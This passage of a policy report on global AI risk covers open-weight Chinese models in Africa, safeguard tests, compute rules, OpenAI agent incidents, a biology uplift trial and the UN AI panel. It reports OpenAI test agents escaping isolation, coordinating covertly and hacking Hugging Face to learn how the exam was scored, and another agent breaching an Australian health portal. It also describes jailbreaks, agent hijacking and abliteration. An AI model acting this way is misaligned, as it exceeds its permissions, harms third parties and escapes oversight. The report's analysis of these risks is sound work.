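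Stolen identities could more easily be used outside Mexico. Scammers abroad could use a Mexican's tax number and address to sound like an official, or to open an account in that person's name. Millions of Mexican citizens live in the United States, and some of them are probably in the files. Gambit did not know what the attacker had done with the identities, if anything. Harm outside Mexico remains conjecture until someone traces a fraud to these records, which would be hard because the same details may have leaked several times.

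Attackers who are not caught can also continue. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, refers to Gambit's findings in its account of a group of attacks whose servers date from February to June 2026. In June, e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026) reported the theft of 405 million records from nine Mexican bodies, again including the tax authority. These records could come from a new break-in or be old data relabelled. But if the same people were responsible, banning their accounts in February did little to stop them, and they would have had several more months to practise before turning to another country.

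Attackers can also reach one country without exploiting weak defences in another. In 2025 suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 targets around the world, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They did not need to go through a poorer country first. Weak response capacity abroad should therefore raise a rich country's estimate of its own risk mainly where its banks, suppliers or software connect it to the weaker country. Nobody has yet measured how large that increase should be for attacks that use AI.

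## DeepSeek's spread in Africa

Anthropic and OpenAI could ban the Mexican attacker because both companies run their models on their own servers. No company can stop someone from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the first open-weight models to rival leading American systems. The company also offers a free chatbot, which has become popular in several African countries.

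### Free, and already on the phone

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's share of the AI market was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Western Europe. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The report shows individual African countries only as shaded bands on a map, and press reports give different figures for them. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 11–14% for a group of countries that includes both.

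American services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, so DeepSeek has few rivals there. In most of Africa people can use ChatGPT, which also has a free version, so price can't fully explain DeepSeek's spread. But the better versions of American chatbots typically cost about $20 a month, which over a year is around a fifth of Ethiopia's GDP per person, and paying usually requires an international bank card. DeepSeek's chatbot requires neither a subscription nor a card.

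Marketing probably also matters. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek and partners such as Huawei promoted the chatbot in African markets and worked with telecoms companies to build it into their services. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often most popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. People may use a default chatbot without comparing it with others.

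These are large shares of small markets. According to Microsoft, only 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. At that rate, an 18% share would mean about 2.5% of working-age people used DeepSeek. Ethiopia's overall rate of generative AI use is probably below the Global South average.

The African estimates are also less certain than they look. Microsoft starts from anonymised records of activity on its own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies and includes a separate adjustment for mobile phones. Many Africans go online only by phone, and hardly any phones run Microsoft's operating system, so the African estimates depend mostly on that adjustment. If phone owners are more likely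 than computer owners to use DeepSeek because it came with the phone, the true African shares could be higher than the estimates.

Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek. It sells AI services, has a large stake in OpenAI and, as ClickOrlando notes, forbids its employees to use DeepSeek. Its president, Brad Smith, complained that Chinese government subsidies let DeepSeek and similar firms undercut American companies on price (Crypto News Navigator's *Microsoft warns China is beating the US in AI influence*). A company that wants Washington's help has a reason to make its Chinese rival look strong. The general pattern is still believable, since it matches what one would expect from sanctions, prices and phone brands.

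### The app and the downloaded copy

People can use a DeepSeek model in three ways, which differ in who can oversee the use. With DeepSeek's own app, conversations go to the company's servers, where it can monitor them, block answers and close accounts. If a business rents access to the model from another cloud provider, such as an American one, only that provider has these controls. If the business downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the business has them.

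Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its openness and its price. Openness matters to software developers, but it probably explains little of DeepSeek's popularity with ordinary users. The American government's testers ran DeepSeek's largest model on some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, which few African businesses could afford. A student in Harare who uses DeepSeek is almost certainly using the app. Microsoft's figures probably miss most of the copies that people run on their own hardware.

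*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer can do while it controls access to a model: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when someone gets around them, decide who may use the model, and withdraw it. A developer that releases the weights gives up these options permanently. If it later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the flawed one.

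A downloaded copy of the model keeps its refusal training until somebody removes it. One method, "abliteration", compares the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one. The difference is often close to a single pattern, and removing that pattern from the weights leaves a model that rarely refuses but keeps most of its other abilities.

DeepSeek's popularity in Africa adds very little to the danger from misuse of open weights, which begins when a developer publishes them. Criminals elsewhere can download the same file whether or not Africans use the app. African adoption mainly affects the risk to users there, who depend on a company that no African regulator oversees. It could have an indirect global effect if a large foreign following encourages Chinese companies to keep releasing weights, but nobody has shown that it does.

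### What the American tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, has tested several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all 19. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

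The differences in safeguards were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the hidden instruction. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

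The hijacking result matters more for users in Africa than the jailbreaking result. A firm in Nairobi that builds an email assistant on DeepSeek has no wish to misuse the model, but a stranger could steal its customers' passwords by sending them a message. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the weights locally and did not test DeepSeek's own service. The app may have extra filters, so we can't infer from the 94% how often the app would comply.

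CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. It reported no similar test for narratives that Washington favours, so the result can only count against the Chinese models.

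CAISI's later evaluations are less favorable to American companies, which is some evidence that it does not simply produce the results its department wants. In 2025 it said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

Politics may have more influence over what CAISI publishes and when. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. In August 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to the department that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna 2026).

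CAISI also found that V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's own, some of which are not public. It was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of public science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private result is probably a better guide to V4 Pro's abilities. CAISI measured only abilities and cost, so the evaluation does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weak safeguards of 2025.

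GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by another Chinese company, Z.ai, did better on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to write code to exploit software flaws without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

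GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, refusing none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two evaluations may differ mainly in how the testers worded the tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise requests that sound malicious, which a competent attacker would avoid making.

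The strongest Chinese model in these tests is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the testers gave the models a way in. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models, with their filters switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, and Moonshot has since released the weights (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

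### A delay of several months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to May, it took the open model with the highest combined benchmark score and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This method favors open models, because one can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

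The government institutes' estimates cover a similar range. The table's estimates for GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the models CAISI found most similar to it.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model, general ability | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 |
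| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |

Epoch's estimate of four months is probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch's figure close to CAISI's eight months. For hacking, though, the gap seems to be shrinking. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

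If these estimates are right, a rule that binds only the leading laboratories mostly delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Suppose a law prevents American companies from selling a strong hacking model without filters and customer checks. Criminals would have to wait perhaps four to eight months for an open model that could do the same things. The law would still have some value, since those months could be enough time to fix a lot of software.

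But the delay helps only those who use it to update their software. Suppose a company with a restricted model finds a flaw in widely used software, a fix comes out the same day, and criminals can exploit the flaw four months later with an open model. An office that installs updates every six months has a one in three chance of still being exposed, because its next update is equally likely to fall at any point in those six months. With a seven-month delay, the office would always have updated in time. A few months' difference in the delay could therefore matter a great deal in places with few technical staff.

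The lag between open and closed models may change. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model would match them between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind. It never managed to run arbitrary code in 41 tests involving known flaws in Chrome, while the best models did so in about half.

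Rules for closed models could also lengthen the lag if open-weight developers train their models partly on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation. But to do more than lengthen the lag, rules would have to cover what companies do before they publish weights, such as testing for dangerous abilities or leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so such rules would need China's cooperation.

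### Why countries might want the weights

AISI warns that open weights carry an irreversible risk, but it also says they bring benefits. An organisation can run a model privately, so its data never goes to the developer. A Kenyan hospital could use one to summarise patients' records without sending them to California or Beijing. An organisation can also build a service around the model knowing that the developer cannot change or discontinue it. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own.

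A foreign government can delay or cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026, as GLM-5.2 became available to everyone, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The administration was worried about safety and national security, but a bank in Accra that had planned to use either model would have had to wait for a decision in which Ghana had no say.

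Support for local languages is another good reason for open weights. A university in Ethiopia or Eritrea could train a model on its own examples to improve its Tigrinya and make it better at refusing harmful requests in that language. Open weights can therefore make a model safer for ordinary users, but they also remove the developer's control over how everyone else uses it.

Low cost may be the strongest argument for DeepSeek in poor countries. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far in the attack, so the gap partly reflects a weaker model. But on tasks that V4 Pro and the older Anthropic model both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and the Anthropic model cost $12.50. Cheap models help fraud gangs and hackers as much as they help a start-up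 in Kampala.

Most of DeepSeek's African users rely on its app, which offers few of these benefits apart from the price. The app sends data to China, DeepSeek can change it or shut it down, and users cannot retrain the model. To get the other benefits, a country needs hardware and people who can run the weights on it. If it rents the hardware from a foreign cloud company, its data still leaves the country and somebody abroad can still end the service. Smaller open models that run on an ordinary computer avoid this problem, but they are less capable.

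### Rules that count computing power

Governments have often decided which AI models need attention by how much computing power was used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed limits on exports of advanced chips and model weights. Trusted allies would have had easy access, while many other countries would have faced quotas. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would withdraw these rules.

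In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that this approach rests on a mistaken belief, the "mirage" of the title, that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Officials like this measure because they can inspect chips at a port and audit a data centre, but cannot easily measure intentions or effects. Gupta and Reddie say that officials first used computing power as a rough sign of danger, but over time it became the thing they tried to control.

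They also argue that developers can make strong general models with less computing power, citing DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on chips that complied with American export controls. Epoch AI's data support this. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one twenty-fourth of the executive order's threshold. That is a fifth of what OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, yet V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scores 126. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scores 147 and may have needed over a hundred times as much computing power as V3.2. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and V3.2 would probably do less well on private tests. But even if the estimates are several times too high or too low, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models as training becomes more efficient.

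Gupta and Reddie also argue that some dangerous systems are small because they do only one job. Ukraine's army uses models with a few million parameters on cheap, low-powered chips. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is for training software to spot the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Companies also export surveillance tools, which are not language models, to states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Gupta and Reddie link these tools to excessive policing, exclusion through biometric systems and the suppression of dissent. In their view, limits on computing power don't address these dangers, and restricting access to chips makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign AI services.

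A count of training operations cannot detect a surveillance system. But officials set the threshold mainly with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats in mind, and a general model is more useful for such attacks than a ship detector. A camera network that tracks protesters in one capital does serious harm there, but it doesn't make a pandemic more likely. The objection about efficient general models therefore matters more for catastrophic risk, while the objection about surveillance mostly concerns exposure.

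Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and would test for it with regularly updated benchmarks. This approach would include a model like Kimi K3 however much it cost to train. But their definition includes anything that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover software that plans an army's fuel deliveries. Small systems are also hard to find, because a graduate student with a laptop can build a model with a few million parameters and has no duty to report it to anyone who might test it.

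## Laboratory incidents and biological weapons

Some serious AI risks hardly depend on how many people use AI or where they live. A company can lose control of a model during a test, before releasing it, and a small group with a contagious biological weapon could start a pandemic. These risks are the best support for analysts who focus first on frontier AI development.

### The attack on Hugging Face

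In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exam called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

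Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

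METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exam was scored, rather than to get the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings. They inferred from a public paper about the exam that the scorer would also check whether an agent had got its string in the intended way, and they searched Hugging Face's servers for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the exam had no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

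Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. Some also wrote in their reasoning that the target was outside their assignment, and attacked it anyway.

METR acknowledges most of the limits of its account. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what is identified in the report. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read them. The number of agents is therefore more certain than their motive, which METR had to infer from what the agents wrote.

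The agents obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets, which people around the world download. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

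The attack fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI could switch off the computers the agents ran on. That is not very reassuring, though, because for more than a week OpenAI did not know that it needed to. It began stopping the runs on 19 July, by which time the agents also had full administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

No customer in any country caused the attack. The agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, but that customer was a victim. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Foreign subscriptions help pay for OpenAI's research, but banning ChatGPT outside the United States would probably not have prevented the attack. Isolating the test computers better might have prevented it.

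OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. If so, people with much weaker security than OpenAI's could run agents like these on any rented server. Where agents run and who monitors them would then matter more than in July.

### A Medicare portal in Australia

An OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system in June. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, also for internal use only, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files.

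IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that the agent ran commands, copied credentials and wrote files on the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

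The agent went to Australian servers because its question was about Australia. Australians' own use of AI did not cause the breach. OpenAI trains its models on detailed research questions about many subjects, so an agent with the same fault could have tried to break into the statistics office of any country that a question covered, including one where hardly anyone uses ChatGPT.

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days and the Australian government for nine. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company waited another 29 days, until 10 September, before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message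 the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later.

The email was also wrong to say that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. The company's statement of 28 September said that the agent had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had held back because it wanted more facts first. He said it had learned that an early warning with partial information is better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

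Australia did not detect the breach itself, though Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock. Kwon called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the email. Weak response capacity is therefore a problem in rich countries too. A country without a working cyber response team would still be worse off, because it might have nobody to read such an email or check whether it was true.

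OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Australia had a prime minister who could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive and a parliament that could question Kwon in person. A small African state would probably find it harder to get the same attention.

This case gives each side of the dispute some support. The cause was in a laboratory, as frontier-centred analysts would expect, and tests of ChatGPT in Australian hospitals or offices would not have revealed it, because the faulty model was not for sale. But the victim was in a country that builds no frontier models, and the damage depended partly on how soon that country heard about the breach and how it responded. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.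 Such a law would help a country in this position more than further testing of the products its people use.

### Why one group could be enough

A biological weapon could cause a global catastrophe even if only one group ever succeeded in making one, because a contagious disease spreads without further work by the attacker. A scam gang that wants to double its income, by contrast, has to reach about twice as many people or take twice as much from each.

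Suppose *N* groups in the world would seriously try to cause a pandemic, and each has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten groups each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raises each group's chance to 3%, the overall chance rises to about 26%. Nobody knows the true values. A hundred million more people using chatbots for coursework would not change the number of groups or each group's chance. Wider use could matter if it gave additional dangerous groups access to AI, but a determined group does not have to wait for AI to become popular in its country. For example, workers in the scam compounds reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

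Even groups with resources have had a very low chance of successfully making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried in the 1990s and failed. In 1995 it instead used nerve gas to kill more than a dozen people in Tokyo. The worry is that AI could supply the knowledge and troubleshooting that such a group lacks.

Leading developers have thresholds for this risk that trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's policy that year set its lower threshold at help for people with a basic technical background and its higher one at substantial help to a state's weapons programme. In May 2025 Anthropic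 applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold.

These thresholds are based on what a model could do for one user or group, regardless of how many users there are or what country they live in, which is sensible for this kind of weapon.

### The laboratory trial

Most public studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology have tested written plans or the ability to find information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety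 filters switched off.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

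The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because with only nine successes in total, the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is also wide and is consistent with AI giving no benefit.

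The partial results mostly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI helped much less where people needed exact technical details, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell between the second week and the eighth.

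Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, so AI was not necessary for these tasks even in mid-2025. But an attacker would have to do more than these tasks, and most would-be attackers don't have a well-equipped laboratory. The participants also differed from the group in the formula above, because they were beginners working alone. The trial tested whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. A group that already includes a trained biologist would need different help, and the trial did not measure how much of that help AI could give.

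The models tested are now more than a year old, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of newer ones. The result is good evidence that chatbots did not make biological weapons easy for novices in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about what chatbots can do now. A similar trial would need many more participants, or easier tasks, to measure a moderate effect.

### How large an outbreak becomes

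The developers' thresholds concern the chance that someone starts an outbreak. The number of deaths also depends on how quickly health workers notice the disease, isolate patients and treat them.

Suppose that each infected person infects two others a week later. There are eight new cases in the third week and 1,024 in the tenth. If health workers then reduce the number that each case infects to *r*, and *r* is less than 1, the number of further cases will be about

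*C* × *r*/(1 − *r*),

where *C* is the number of new cases in the week when control begins. With *r* at one half, the further cases equal *C*. An outbreak that they control in the third week infects 23 people in all, and one that they control in the tenth infects 3,071. Real epidemics are less regular than this, but a delay of seven weeks can plainly make the difference between a local emergency and a national one.

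The West African Ebola epidemic is the best-known example. The first patient probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but laboratories identified the virus only in March 2014. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,000 people and killed over 11,000. When an infected traveller reached Lagos in July 2014, doctors suspected Ebola within days, and health workers traced his contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths. It had an advantage over Guinea because the region was already on alert for Ebola by July, but Lagos is an enormous city and the outbreak could have been far worse.

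More systematic evidence comes from a study of the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it to the health authorities within one day, and complete the first response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Global Health*, applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, three of which are low-income countries. Health workers detected 54% of the events within a week, but only 27% met the whole target. The true record is probably worse, because the events were not a random sample and the study could not include outbreaks that nobody detected. It may also have worsened since, because in 2025 the United States closed USAID, the aid agency that had paid for a good deal of disease surveillance in Africa.

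Care matters as well as detection, and a poor country can respond well to a dangerous disease. Rwanda, also a low-income country, had an outbreak of Marburg virus in late 2024. The virus killed 15 of 66 patients, or 23%, compared with an average of about half in earlier outbreaks. Many of the patients were health workers who reached hospital early, which helped, but Rwanda also provided intensive care and experimental treatments quickly.

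The COVID-19 pandemic is a reason not to expect too much from formal capacity. The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by how well they were prepared for epidemics, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. If an attacker released a pathogen that, like the COVID-19 virus, spread before people had symptoms, early detection in one country might not contain it. Early detection would still give scientists elsewhere more time to develop tests and vaccines, provided that governments report what they find. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days, which gives governments a reason to be less open in future.

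Infected people carry pathogens across borders, so one country's weak capacity to respond to an outbreak endangers other countries much more directly than weak capacity to respond to most cyberattacks does. An outbreak that a clinic in rural Guinea misses for ten weeks can reach Paris or Shanghai, regardless of who started it or where they got help. An estimate of biological risk that covers only the AI model and the attacker therefore omits response capacity, which partly determines how many people die.

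But slow detection in a low-income country would be just as dangerous if nobody there used AI, and it would also be dangerous in a natural outbreak. This omission supports the critics' claim that conditions in the Global South affect catastrophic risk, but not the narrower claim that the way people there use AI affects it.

Local AI use in clinics could affect whether outbreaks are detected, because someone has to notice that a patient's fever is unusual. Penda's tool in Nairobi improved the histories that clinical officers took, which might help them notice unusual cases. The tool might also steer them towards common local diseases and away from a rare one, since Penda wrote its instructions with those diseases in mind. Researchers could test for both effects fairly cheaply by giving such a tool the records of the first patients in past outbreaks and checking how often it recommended a laboratory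 test or a call to the health authorities.

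## The UN scientific panel and the Bridgetown summit

In 2026 the United Nations tried twice to widen the official account of AI risk. In July a panel of scientists published an assessment for every government, including those whose countries build no frontier models. In November the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked at a summit in Barbados for a common way of managing the risks. African researchers and governments have their own proposals. Some critics of these efforts think poor countries suffer mainly from having too little AI, while others fear that a broader idea of safety will draw effort away from preventing catastrophe.

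### Forty scientists and three months

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members don't represent their governments. Eight come from African countries, and two each from the United States and China. Some work outside the country they are listed under. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

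The panel's job is to set out the evidence and the disagreements without prescribing policy. Its founding resolution limits it to non-military matters, so autonomous weapons and states' biological weapons programmes are outside its remit. Members first met in March and had about three months to write, so their preliminary report, which the United Nations published in July, is a survey of existing research. The members broadly agree with it, but none has to endorse every point. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

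### Which findings rest on data

The panel's figures on who builds AI are its most reliable. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Which models count as notable is a matter of judgment, and some clusters are secret, but no plausible correction would change the finding that AI development is concentrated in these two countries.

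The panel also says that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. It cites no source for this in its main summary, but its economics chapter cites research by the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, which found that AI affects different kinds of work in poorer countries. This finding is a good reason to doubt that American results hold elsewhere, but it isn't a count of where the studies come from. The panel's claim is still very likely true. Yong and colleagues did such a count for research on language-model safety and found that English dominated.

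The panel's best example of local conditions changing AI's effects compares the United States and Denmark, both rich countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI saw employment fall by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this as evidence that institutions matter. They may, but the American figure is for one age group, and the panel does not say that the Danish one is, so some of the difference could come from comparing different workers.

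A third finding is closer to Orembo's argument. The panel says the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has limited local resilience and capacity to reduce harm. The panel cites a dataset of stereotypes about people from different places, which cannot support this claim. A later passage makes a similar claim and cites three sources that are not about misuse: an article on "AI colonialism", a study of AI's water use and a report on the supply of minerals.

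Part of the claim has better evidence. Low-income countries have few cyber response teams, which supports the view that recovery takes longer there. This doesn't show that misuse is more common there or does more damage in total, and scam gangs have good reason to prefer victims with savings. The panel's statement is best read as the judgement of 40 well-informed people.

Some of the evidence on benefits is weak too. The panel reports that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from AI support for clinicians, and cites a preprint whose first author, Bilal Mateen, is a member of the panel. Mateen also co-wrote the paper on the trial of Penda's tool that followed patients for 14 days, which could not establish that the patients did better. The panel also reports 93% diagnostic accuracy for an AI health assistant, against 85% for a foreign competitor, citing a trade magazine article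 about a product from the health arm of Sber, a Russian bank.

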